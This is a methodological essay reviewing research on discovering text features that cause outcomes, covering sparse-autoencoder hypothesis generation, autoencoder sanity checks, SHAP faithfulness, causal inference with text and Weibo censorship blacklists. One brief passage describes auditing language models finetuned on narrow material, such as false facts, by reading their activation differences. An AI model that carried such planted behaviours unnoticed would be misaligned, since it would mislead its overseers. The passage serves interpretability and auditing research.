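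A language model marks which held-out texts fit each hypothesis, and an algorithm pairs the hypotheses with the true topics. The score is the average F1, from 0 to 1, between the texts that fit a hypothesis and the texts that belong to its topic. A hypothesis with unexpected wording can therefore score well if it picks out the right texts. The method scored at least 0.06 higher than every alternative.

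The test conditions favoured the method. The researchers told it how many topics to find, and each of the five topics covered on average 3% of the articles or almost 5% of the bills. One would also expect an embedding to capture a text's overall subject better than its other features. A blacklisted string may leave little trace in 1,536 numbers that summarise an entire post, so success on topics is weak evidence that the method would have found "Wuhan virus" on Baidu's list.

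On three real datasets, 45 of the method's 60 hypotheses were statistically significant predictors of the outcome in held-out texts, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. One dataset comes from a website that randomly showed readers one of two headlines for the same article, so any reliable difference in clicks must come from the headlines. But two headlines differ in many ways, and a hypothesis such as "mentions being surprised or shocked" may describe something that only accompanies the real cause.

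### Adjusting for what the researcher already knows

Talk of national parks predicts a US politician's party because public land is unevenly distributed across the states, though the parks aren't a partisan issue. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, use this example to argue for comparing texts within groups that the researcher chooses, such as speeches on the same policy. Pryzant and colleagues made a similar adjustment for single words. Xu and colleagues keep the autoencoder and change only the selection of features, in one of two ways:

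- Demeaning subtracts each group's average from the features and the outcome, so only differences within groups remain. It also gives small groups more weight.
- Interaction terms multiply each feature by the group variable, which lets a feature have a different effect in each group.

They tested both on pairs of collections of bills, A and B, with known differences. In the first test, the two collections contained different subtopics of the same six topics. Only the differences within three social-policy topics counted, and the methods with adjustment received indicators for those three. The parameter r controls how common the three topics are in A. In the second test, five subtopics belonged to A before 2011 and to B afterwards, and for another five the order was reversed. The table shows the average F1.

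| How the hypotheses were made | r = 0.5 | r = 0.35 | r = 0.2 | Direction reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 regression without adjustment | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Demeaning with reweighting | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Interaction terms | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Language model given arbitrary examples | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Language model given correct examples | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

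The last row is a practical ceiling, because even a model that sees the right examples does not describe the topics perfectly. In three of the four columns, the unadjusted regression scored at most 0.01 higher than a language model comparing arbitrary sets of texts. In the first test, though, the regression may have found real differences in the other three topics, for which it got no credit. The demeaned version was given the group labels, so its higher score shows that it can use a researcher's knowledge, not that it discovers more from the same information. The labels aren't enough by themselves, since a language model that saw sampled texts with the same labels scored 0.41, 0.18 and 0.08 as r fell.

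When the direction reverses, each subtopic's associations with A in the two periods cancel out, so the unadjusted regression detects almost no association. Only interaction terms helped here, but they did not help in the first test. A researcher therefore has to judge in advance whether a reversal is likely. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that reversals are rare.

For each of two real datasets, Xu and colleagues also asked two experts to rate how helpful the hypotheses were. Hypotheses found only with demeaning averaged 3.1 out of 5, and those found only without it averaged 2.5, but each average covers only five hypotheses. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot correct for variables the researcher leaves out or turn a hypothesis into a causal claim.

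### Rules hidden in generated texts

A topic is an easy cause to find because it runs throughout the text, and each topic in the test of Movva and colleagues was enough by itself to produce the outcome. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) built harder cases in *HypoBench*. They chose some features, linked them to an outcome through a logistic regression with random weights or a small decision tree, and had a language model write texts that express the features. One rule for college admission requires an A in mathematics and at least one publication, but first-generation students can get in with a B+. The method being tested receives the texts and outcomes and must state the rule.

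The researchers can make a task harder by adding features, irrelevant details, wrong labels or deeper decision trees. They can also have the text imply features instead of stating them. For example, an easy text might state that a voter endorses the Democratic party, while a subtle one might mention that the voter was "taken aback" by criticism of a Supreme Court decision.

The main score, the hypothesis discovery rate, is the share of true features that a method finds multiplied by the average correctness of the relationships it reports for them. GPT-4o rates the correctness of each relationship from 0 to 1. If a rule has four features and a method finds three, with relationships rated 1, 1 and 0.5, the rate is 0.75 × 0.833, or about 62.5%.

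The best model reached 93.8% on the basic tasks but only 38.8% on harder ones. The second figure could mean that it found 39% of the features and earned full credit for each, or that it found 78% and earned half credit for each. Like recall, the rate doesn't penalize false hypotheses. These results are from April 2025, and current language models may do much better.

### Does an autoencoder find the true features?

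Movva and colleagues' method can only propose hypotheses about features that its autoencoder has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether autoencoders learn the right features by replacing a network's activations with artificial ones whose features are known. Each activation is a list of 100 numbers, x = Σ aᵢfᵢ, where f₁ to f₃₂₀₀ are random directions and only about 20 of the coefficients aᵢ are nonzero. There are far more features than numbers in the list, as many researchers believe is also true in language models. The autoencoders had the correct settings, with 3,200 features of their own and about 20 active at a time.

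The measure of recovery for a true feature is its cosine similarity to the closest direction that the autoencoder learned:

Recovery(fᵢ) = maxⱼ fᵢ·dⱼ / (‖fᵢ‖‖dⱼ‖),

where dⱼ is what the autoencoder's feature j contributes when the autoencoder rebuilds x. It is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Researchers more often report explained variance, which is 1 minus the squared error of the rebuilt activations divided by their total variance. They can calculate it without knowing the true features.

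A sparse autoencoder can explain most of the variance and still recover few of the features. When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of the three, BatchTopK, had a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only three of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, the most common features were active in one in 16 samples and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance in that version, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%.

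Nearly all the recovered features were common. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, so an autoencoder can rebuild much of the data without learning the rest. TopK, the design Movva and colleagues use, was the most successful but still missed over half the features. If the same happens with real texts, rare causes will often be missing from the hypotheses. The convolutional network also tended to miss the less common blacklist entries in the Weibo posts.

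*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses more realistic artificial data. Some of its 16,384 features tend to occur together, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies, in which a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each autoencoder feature as a detector for the true feature it most resembles. The best autoencoder design had an average F1 of about 0.88, while classifiers trained on labelled examples of the most common true features averaged 0.97.

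The score of 0.88 and the 7–9% figure measure different things. Korznikov and colleagues count how many true features the autoencoder found, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how well each learned feature detects a true one. Their autoencoders had only 4,096 features, so at least three-quarters of the true features had no detector of their own, and F1 does not count these omissions. They chose a small autoencoder because real language models probably have more features than any autoencoder trained on them.

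They also found that better reconstruction can come with worse recovery. The Matching Pursuit design explained the most variance but scored poorly on F1. When they crowded the features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its F1 fell.

It is less clear which design is best. Matryoshka, which also trains smaller subsets of its features to rebuild the data alone, came first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests. But it came last when Korznikov and colleagues ran their own versions on the same benchmark, with an average cosine similarity of 0.31 against 0.64 for TopK. Different training settings may explain this.

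### Partly random autoencoders

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers judge autoencoders by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether they could use these scores to distinguish fully trained autoencoders from ones with some weights frozen at random values. They trained both kinds on the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders.

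| | Fully trained | Directions kept near random values | Directions fixed at random | Triggers fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy of the best single feature at detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Success at editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

A feature's direction is what it adds to the rebuilt activation, and its trigger is the pattern that activates it. A fourth score measures how well a language model can describe the features. The autoencoder with nearly random directions scored 0.88, and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

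No single baseline matches fully trained autoencoders on every score. Across all the models and layers tested, the fully trained autoencoders did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on detecting concepts and editing facts. The paper's conclusion that its baselines match them is therefore a little too strong.

The directions in the second column are also not fully random. They must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, but a direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature that was perpendicular to the starting value. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces this to about 0.31. The scores for detection and editing were still 0.64 and 0.68 under the stricter limit, so the main criticism still holds that an autoencoder can do well on these scores without having found the true features. One reason is that among 73,728 features, a few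 will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

### Importance and direction

A researcher who has a set of features may also want to know which of them drive a prediction. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether SHAP, a popular family of methods for calculating Shapley values, can identify them. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to recognise positive film reviews from the features of an autoencoder for GPT-2. They then steered GPT-2 by increasing each feature's activation inside the model, and compared the feature's attribution score with the resulting change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

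Xie and Al-Moubayed calculate two rank correlations over 116 features because a score can match the size of an effect but have the wrong sign. The importance correlation ignores signs, and the direction correlation includes them.

| Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Classifier's own weight, linear classifier | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |
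| Integrated gradients, neural network | 0.28 | −0.05 |

SHAP had some success at finding the features that matter, and the classifier's weights had some success at identifying the direction of their effects, but neither had any success at the other task. On the neural network, SHAP and the two gradient methods agreed with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) much more than any of them agreed with steering, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that they are right.

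Averaging may explain most of the linear classifier's failure on direction. The SHAP score of a feature in one sentence is its weight times the difference between its activation and a background average. Xie and Al-Moubayed average this score over 2,000 sentences, but the background comes from the same collection of reviews, so the two average activations differ only by chance. If a feature has a weight of +2 and an average activation of 0.50 in the background and 0.48 in the 2,000 sentences, its average score is −0.04, although the feature always counts towards a positive review. Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem. Among the active features, their correlation with the direction of the effect was 0.14, which is still weak but better than the −0.31 for averaged scores.

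The comparison also involves two systems, because the scores explain the classifier but steering changes GPT-2. A score could therefore be faithful to the classifier and still predict the effect of steering badly. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design to find out whether the scores reveal what matters to the language model.

They also edited 100 pairs of sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a clause expressing an opinion, a feature whose activation had changed outranked an unchanged one 79% of the time, where 50% is chance. When they deleted the only opinionated word, this happened 52% of the time. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The result may also be partly due to the deleted word's features no longer being active, which makes this another case of a missing cue. All these results come from one task and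 one small, old model.

### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) respond to such negative results in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They concede that sparse autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts, such as detecting a given concept or steering a model with it, but argue that the tools are especially powerful for discovering concepts that nobody has thought of. One of their main examples is the hypothesis method, which members of the group developed.

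The distinction fits several of the results. Classifiers trained on labels beat autoencoders in *SynthSAEBench*, but nobody can label examples of a concept they haven't thought of. The failures of SHAP scores to predict steering matter for acting on features, but a researcher who only wants a list of candidates doesn't need to steer. A feature can also suggest a concept without being a true component of the language model. Peng and colleagues point out that researchers can then label the texts for that concept directly, without the autoencoder. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* applies similar features to economics and combines them with tests of many hypotheses at once, though estimating the size of an effect raises further problems.

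Testing on held-out texts can identify false hypotheses, but the low recovery of rare features is harder to fix this way because testing can't reveal a concept that the autoencoder never represented.

The random baselines also raise doubt about whether the hypotheses are good because the autoencoder was trained. Peng and colleagues report that selecting features directly from the text embeddings, without an autoencoder, gives worse hypotheses. This supports using an autoencoder but doesn't show that its directions have to be learned. Running Movva and colleagues' method on the known topics with a partly random autoencoder would directly test whether they do.

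## Does finding the right phrase give the right size of effect?

Filters, themes, phrases and written hypotheses are all candidate causes. Anyone who wants to act on them also needs to know how much each one matters. For example, a person writing a complaint would like to know whether giving dates raises the chance of a timely answer by one percentage point or by thirty. One way to estimate this is to regress the outcome on the discovered features and read each coefficient as an effect. Ayers and colleagues did this with their network's filters, and for the Weibo posts we can compare the coefficients with an exactly known effect.

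### What the regression has to assume

A coefficient describes how the outcome differs between texts that have more or less of a feature. Fong and Grimmer set out conditions in 2016 under which the difference is also an effect, and revised them in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2021). In plain words, they are:

- Each person's response depends only on the text that person reads, not on what others read.
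- Which text a person reads has nothing to do with how that person would respond. Researchers can ensure this by assigning texts at random.
- Any combination of the other features can occur both with and without the feature in question.
- Features that nobody measured either have no effect on the response or are unrelated to the measured ones.

A regression that simply adds up the features' contributions also assumes that each feature has the same effect whatever else the text contains.

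The condition about unmeasured features is the hardest to defend. In 2016, Fong and Grimmer assumed that the discovered features captured everything in a text that affects the response, and concluded that assigning texts at random was enough to estimate the features' effects. Their later paper shows that without this assumption, random assignment is not enough, because it makes the readers of different texts comparable but the texts can still differ in unmeasured features that affect the response.

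They illustrate this with invented figures for the effect of negative campaign advertisements on turnout. The unmeasured feature is whether an advertisement is about policy.

| | Turnout, other ads | Turnout, negative ads | Effect | Share of other ads | Share of negative ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not about policy | 40% | 35% | −5 points | 33% | 75% |
| About policy | 50% | 39% | −11 points | 67% | 25% |

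Half of all the advertisements are about policy, so a negative one lowers turnout by 8 points on average. But a simple comparison gives 36% turnout for negative advertisements and 46.7% for the others, a difference of 10.7 points. The extra 2.7 points arise because negative advertisements are less often about policy, and randomly assigning advertisements to viewers would not remove them.

Researchers can't check this condition directly because it concerns features they didn't measure. It also can't hold for every conceivable feature. Fong and Grimmer imagine a copy of the measured feature with the label flipped for 20% of the texts that have the feature and 20% of those that don't. The copy would be correlated with the original and would appear to affect the response. Researchers therefore have to argue about particular features that could plausibly matter.

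Every possible confounder of this kind is in the text, so a researcher who thinks of one can measure it and add it to the regression, which is an advantage over fields such as diet research. Fong and Grimmer advise starting with features that are common and likely to affect the outcome, and leaving out any consequence of the feature under study. For example, an attack usually has a hostile tone because it is an attack, so holding the tone fixed would remove part of the attack's effect.

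Baidu's blacklist violates at least two of the conditions. The entry "deputy governor" (副省长) contains another entry, "governor" (省长), so no post can have the longer phrase without the shorter one. Posts about provincial party secretaries probably also tend to mention governors, and the network found the entry for party secretaries but missed the one for governors. The coefficient for party secretaries may therefore include some of the governors' effect.

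### Why discovery and estimation need different texts

*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* recommends discovering features on one part of the data and estimating their effects on another, partly to avoid overfitting. If a researcher tests 1,000 phrases that have no effect, about 50 will pass a test at the 5% level by chance. Their estimated effects will look large because the researcher selected them for being large. On new texts, only two or three of the 50 should pass again.

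The other reason is that the features also depend on the data. The paper imagines an experiment in which four people write about politics. With the treatment, the first two would write about candidates' morals and the last two about polarisation. Without it, the first two would write about taxes and the last two about immigration. If the researcher happens to treat the first two, the texts cover only morals and immigration, so these become the categories. If the researcher treats the last two, the categories are taxes and polarisation. Different random assignments can therefore lead to estimates of different things, so there is no single quantity that an estimate could get right or wrong. The researcher can solve this by settling the categories on one part of the data before estimating anything on the other.

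Ayers and colleagues followed this advice, training the filters on one set of posts and estimating the coefficients on another. Splitting the data doesn't remove confounding, however, because "candlelight" would predict blocked messages equally well in both sets. They computed their intervals by resampling the test posts 1,000 times with the same filters, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty about which filters a retrained network would have learned.

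### A known effect and an estimate of 0.23

Baidu's rule determines the effect of a listed phrase exactly. Adding the phrase to a post that the service would otherwise pass changes the outcome from 0 to 1. Adding it to a post that already matches another entry changes nothing. If q is the share of posts that other entries would flag anyway, the average effect is

1 × (1 − q) + 0 × q = 1 − q.

"Wuhan virus" accounts for 23.9% of flagged posts. If the blacklist flags half of all posts and each flagged post matches only one entry, then the share of posts flagged for other entries is q = 0.5 × (1 − 0.239) = 0.38, and the phrase's average effect is 1 − q = 0.62. If the blacklist flags one post in five, the average effect is 0.85. But the leading filter for this phrase has a coefficient of only 0.23, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.28. Adding the phrase to a post with no other listed phrase raises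 the risk of a flag by 100 percentage points, not the 23 that a reader would infer by taking the coefficient at face value.

The units differ, because the coefficient refers to a rise of 1 in the filter's activation rather than to the addition of a phrase. Activations lie between 0 and 1, so a phrase might raise one from 0.2 to 0.7. That would imply a change of 0.5 × 0.23, or about 0.12, so converting the units makes the gap larger.

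Duplicate filters explain much more of it. The four filters that match "Wuhan virus" have coefficients of 0.23, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.10. Each coefficient describes the effect of raising one activation while the others stay the same, but naming the Wuhan Institute of Virology probably activates all four. Together they could raise the prediction by up to 0.50. Two other filters have fragments of the institute's name among their top phrases, so the total could be higher.

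Interactions between phrases matter because a second listed phrase adds nothing to the first. Suppose the list has only two entries, and each appears independently in half of the posts. The best additive regression gives each phrase a coefficient of 0.5. It predicts 0.25 for posts with neither phrase, 0.75 for posts with one and 1.25 for posts with both. The correct values are 0, 1 and 1. Each coefficient is the correct average effect, but adding a phrase to a particular post has an effect of 1 if the other phrase is absent and 0 if it is present. An entry that requires two terms has the opposite pattern, since adding "inaction" matters only if the post also mentions the local government.

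The average also depends on which texts the researcher averages over. In 2016, Fong and Grimmer followed a convention of giving equal weight to every combination of the other features. If there are ten phrases and each triggers a flag by itself, any one phrase can appear with 2⁹ = 512 combinations of the other nine, and it makes a difference only when none of them is present. By this definition its effect is 1/512, or about 0.002, though the service flags every post that contains it. Both 0.62 and 0.002 are correct, but they are averages over different collections of posts, and a regression table that doesn't specify the collection is easy to misread.

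Finally, a filter is an imperfect detector of its phrase. Suppose a filter responds to 200 posts, only 100 of which contain the phrase, and other entries flag 38% of posts whether or not they contain it. The service then flags all 100 posts with the phrase and 38 of the others, or 69% of the 200. It flags 38% of posts that neither contain the phrase nor trigger the filter, so the estimated effect is 0.31, half the correct value of 0.62.

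These errors can also distort comparisons between phrases. The coefficient is 0.26 for the party secretary filter and 0.07 for the filter that matches the Shincheonji Church, a religious group, even though matching either filter is enough to get an otherwise acceptable post flagged. Ayers and colleagues offer the estimates only as a proof of concept, and they are not reliable enough for more than that.

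### Generating texts that differ in one feature

Feldman and colleagues generate texts in which they vary a chosen feature, rather than relying on texts people have already written. They steer a language model as it writes by adding the direction of one sparse autoencoder feature to its internal activations, at a strength they control.

In one example, Feldman and colleagues have the model write a council member's reply to a resident who wants the city to ban leaf blowers, and they increase the strength of a feature for insults. At zero strength, the reply supports the ban. At moderate strength, it politely raises objections, and at high strength, it mocks the resident. Steering changes the council member's position as well as the rudeness, so a reader who dislikes the last reply could be reacting to either.

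It is hard to control for the rest of the text using an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text), because the embedding also encodes the insults. It therefore predicts almost perfectly which replies are insulting, so there are hardly any insulting and polite replies with similar embeddings to compare.

Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, prove a limit on how many comparable texts remain. Let R be the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve in telling the two groups apart from the embedding. Then at most a share R/m of the texts have a probability between m and 1 − m of being in the treated group. If R is 1%, at most 10% of texts have a probability between 10% and 90%.

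To remedy this, Feldman and colleagues residualise the embedding. They predict each of its numbers from the group a text belongs to, subtract the prediction and use the remainders as controls. To test this, they generated 607,500 steered responses to 900 real texts. For each feature, they compared the 20% of responses in which it was strongest with the 20% in which it was weakest. They simulated the outcomes so that the true average effect was 5. The table gives the range of average errors across three language models.

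| Controls | Average error, ignoring sign |
|---|---|
| Full embedding | 3.9–4.3 |
| Residualised embedding | 1.2–1.6 |
| Embedding without its main direction of variation | 1.0–1.2 |

With the full embedding, the estimates were off by about 80% of the true effect. Residualising reduced this error to about 24–32%, which is still substantial.

The test is also easier for the method than a test with real readers would be. Feldman and colleagues calculated the simulated outcomes from the residualised embeddings, so the outcomes depended on exactly the information that the method kept. The table also excludes features that responded poorly to steering. For such features in the Qwen model, the average error after residualising was 379, compared with 1.8 for the full embedding.

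Neubrander and colleagues object to erasing everything in the controls that predicts the treatment, because confounders predict it too. If insulting replies tend to oppose the ban, residualising removes the average difference in position along with the insults. The controls then have the same average in both groups, so an ordinary linear regression estimates exactly the same effect as it would without them. Feldman and colleagues use a more flexible estimator, but the simulation gives little reason to think that it avoids the problem. They do prove that the bias is at most 2Lδ, but δ is unknown for real texts. Here δ measures how much the other features still differ between the groups after adjustment, and L measures how strongly the outcome responds to those features.

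Neubrander and colleagues instead propose hiding the words that define the treatment before computing the embedding. With "loved" and "hated" masked, the embeddings of "I loved this book!" and "I hated this movie!" can still reflect the difference between a book and a film. In their simulations, masking led to less bias than using the unmasked text. Masking should work well for a blacklisted phrase once somebody has identified it, but insults are harder to mask because people can express them in so many ways.

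### When the text is only a confounder

*Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (Zhong, Keith and Field, 2026) studies an easier problem, in which the treatment is outside the text. For example, the topic of a news article may influence both whether people read it on a phone and whether they share it. To estimate how reading on a phone affects sharing, one has to adjust for the topic.

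The method trains a sparse autoencoder with 128 features on the texts and selects features that predict the treatment, adding more until the remaining ones no longer improve the prediction. It then matches treated texts to untreated ones with similar values of the selected features. In the test, the texts and topics are real, but the treatment and outcome are simulated, with a true effect of 2. The method doesn't receive the topics. The table shows averages over 100 simulations for newsgroup posts, where the confounder is whether a post is about computers, and for EU laws, which can each have several of five topics. Coverage is how often the confidence interval contained the true effect.

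| Adjustment | Posts: error | Posts: coverage | Posts: treated texts kept | Laws: error | Laws: coverage | Laws: treated texts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0% | – | 0.286 | 0% | – |
| Full embedding, machine-learning estimator | 0.187 | 0% | – | 0.291 | 0% | – |
| Topic model, matching | 0.115 | 0% | 2.2% | 0.034 | 59% | 20.9% |
| All autoencoder features, matching | 0.036 | 91% | 0.29% | 0.034 | 92% | 0.25% |
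| Selected autoencoder features, matching | 0.031 | 65% | 15.3% | 0.031 | 91% | 0.42% |

On the posts, matching on autoencoder features removed about four-fifths of the error. Adjusting for the full embedding was worse than not adjusting at all. On the laws, the topic model had about the same error as the autoencoder and kept far more of the texts, but its intervals were less reliable.

In three of the four autoencoder results, matching discarded over 99% of the treated texts. This did little harm because the simulated effect was 2 for every text, so a few matched texts were enough to estimate it. If the effect varied, as it does for a blacklisted phrase, the few matched texts might not represent the rest. The method would also need changes before it could estimate the effects of phrases. An autoencoder feature for the phrase itself would predict the treatment better than any other feature,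 so the procedure would select it as a control, and there would again be a lack of comparable texts.

### Testing a phrase in an experiment

Ayers and colleagues recommend follow-up experiments in which the researcher chooses the wording, so nobody has to interpret a filter or estimate how well it detects a phrase. Inserting the phrase at random also removes its correlation with the topics that usually accompany it.

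In an experiment on Baidu's service, adding "Wuhan virus" to 100 posts that the service passes should produce 100 flags, an effect of 1. Adding it to 100 posts that the service already flags should change nothing. Together, the two results would show the size of the effect and the interaction that the regression missed.

It is hard to change one phrase in a text without changing how human readers understand the rest. Replacing "vigil" with "dinner" in "The candlelight vigil starts at eight" makes the candlelight romantic, and deleting "vigil" leaves a sentence that nobody would write. In the complaints data, the filter for payday loans has a coefficient of −0.10, but a borrower who writes "mortgage" instead is making a different complaint, probably about a different company. Any difference in the response then comes from the texts as a whole and can't safely be attributed to the phrase.

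Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles in two leading political science journals. In 66% of the 29 survey experiments, a difference between the texts other than the one being studied might have produced the effect. They also describe an experiment on voter turnout that compared an appeal to ethnic identity with a message about recycling. Only the ethnic appeal encouraged people to vote and reminded them of the month of the election, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of ethnic identity from the effect of the reminder.

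Even when two texts differ only in the intended way, comparing them measures the effect only in that pair of texts. Of the survey experiments, 97% used a single text for each condition. Recruiting more participants makes the estimate for those texts more precise but doesn't show the effect in other texts. Fong and Grimmer instead wrote many versions of each message for an experiment on American support for protesters in Hong Kong, so incidental details varied within each condition. This let the researchers measure and adjust for differences they had not considered in advance. Information about earlier US commitments substantially increased support both times they ran the experiment.

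Varied wording can also expose a cause with the wrong name, such as the virology institute in place of the string "Wuhan virus".

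## Does success on known causes carry over to unknown ones?

Experiments can test only the phrases someone thinks to test. Results from blacklists and planted cues help find phrases nobody has thought of only if a method that finds known causes also finds unknown ones.

The best argument that results carry over to unknown causes concerns methods that fail on known ones. A planted cue is usually easier to find than a natural cause, because it is common, determines the label by itself and has few competing cues. If a method misses a planted cue, it would be strange to trust it to find a rarer, weaker cause that nobody knows about. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that, before analysing the real model, developers train other models that must use certain features and check that the planned method highlights those features.

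One failed dry run refutes the claim that a method finds whatever drives a label, but no number of successes can prove it. A method that fails 14% of the time would still find the cue in 20 tests out of 20 with a probability of 0.86²⁰, or about 5%, so a failure rate that high remains possible after a perfect score. By the same standard, 59 successes in a row would still leave a failure rate of 5% possible. Both calculations apply only to new tests of the same kind as the old ones.

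A method that fails to recover a known cause may still be useful elsewhere. It might miss the token "#1" because nothing in ordinary text resembles it, and still recognise complaints that threaten legal action. But the failure counts against the method in settings like the test, and against any claim that it works in general.

### What a similar setting has to share

Whether a result carries over depends partly on the form of the cause. In their image experiments, Zhou and colleagues altered pictures of birds in five ways, including watermarks, blurring and changes of hue, and made the alteration the only clue to the label. SHAP did best of five attribution methods, putting 69% of the attribution on the altered area, which covered 40% of the picture on average. However, its success depended strongly on the type of alteration. The ranking of concept-based methods reversed between reviews edited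 by people and texts generated from a causal model.

The visibility of the cause also matters. Zhou and colleagues varied how visible each alteration was, for example by changing the font size of the watermark. SHAP found larger watermarks more easily, although the classifiers relied on the small ones too. This is a problem because people most need help finding artefacts they would not notice themselves.

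Planted behaviours in language models may be too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models trained on narrow material, such as false facts about baking cakes. It compares each model's internal activations with those of the same model before this training, on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. Although these texts are unrelated to cakes, the average difference translates into words such as "culinary". An AI agent given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only question the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, though it sometimes made the model learn the behaviour less well. A tool that succeeds on such models may be detecting the narrow training, and a behaviour learned from varied data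 might leave no comparable trace.

Success also depends on the model being explained. The gradient norm, for example, did well on BERT and poorly on an LSTM. Some findings do carry over to other models. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) transferred tools such as a sentiment detector across 110 pairs of language models by fitting a map between the models' activations. How much transferred depended on the texts used to fit the map, so this kind of transfer also requires similar data.

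Longer texts give a method more chances to go wrong. If each irrelevant word has a 0.1% chance of outscoring the true cause, independently of the others, the cause ranks first in 98% of 20-word texts but only 37% of 1,000-word texts.

Finally, other features usually predict the label alongside a natural cause. Zhou and colleagues imitated this by training 120 classifiers in which the original picture predicted the label to varying degrees. As the picture became more informative, a method could correctly give the alteration less of the attribution. SHAP did this for watermarks, but no method did it for the other alterations. A test with random labels would not have revealed this problem, because the cue is then the only feature that predicts the label.

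### When nobody says what to look for

An explanation can contain the cause and still not help a person who doesn't recognise it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class, then added the same artefact to new pictures from other classes. If this made a model switch to the artefact's class more than 85% of the time, they counted the model as relying on the artefact. Models that switched less than 10% of the time for every artefact served as controls.

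The table shows how closely four kinds of attribution map matched the tag's location. Adebayo and colleagues treat scores of 0.5–0.7 as moderate similarity and scores above 0.75 as high.

| Method | Hands, model relies on tag | Hands, model ignores tag | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
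| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Every method located the tag when the model relied on it, so all of them would have passed a test on known causes. But the maps also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag better in models that ignored it than in models that relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

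Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend using a dog classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only some participants that the classifier might rely on an artefact. The table gives the median ratings for the classifier that did rely on one.

| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
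| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues rightly conclude that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject the faulty model, but some explanations did help them tell it from a sound one. Unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the sound model 4 and the faulty one 3, whereas those without explanations rated both 4. TCAV, the only method that led warned participants to reject the faulty model, measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, so it can't help with an artefact that nobody has thought to define.

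Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the similarity scores are very hard to interpret. In their example, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for locating a known artefact, where a perfect explanation would score 1. They instead used pictures of simple shapes to train 100 models that relied on an artefact and 100 that didn't. They then had a classifier predict from an explanation which kind of model it came from. With a small square as the artefact, the classifier was right for 80% of attribution maps from models it had not seen. It was right 84% of the time even on pictures without the square, if they belonged to the class that the square had marked in training.

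The explanations therefore contain information about the artefact that people often can't perceive. However, the classifier was trained on explanations from 70 models with the same artefact and 70 without it, so the artefact was unknown only in a weak sense. A developer facing a truly unknown artefact wouldn't have such a set of models to train on.

All of this evidence concerns images. A list of words is easier to read than a coloured map, so people may do better with text, at least when the cause is a strange token rather than an ordinary word such as "the".

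### Complaints without an answer key

Ayers and colleagues could compare their Weibo filters with a blacklist, but nobody has a list of the reasons companies answered some consumer complaints late. The two applications also differ in most ways that affect whether success on one carries over to the other.

| | Weibo posts | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the outcome | One blacklist | Many companies |
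| Form of the causes | Fixed strings | Unknown |
| Number and language of texts | 28,386, Chinese | 6,848, English |
| Length of each token's vector | 288 | 128 |
| Accuracy | 87% | 76% |

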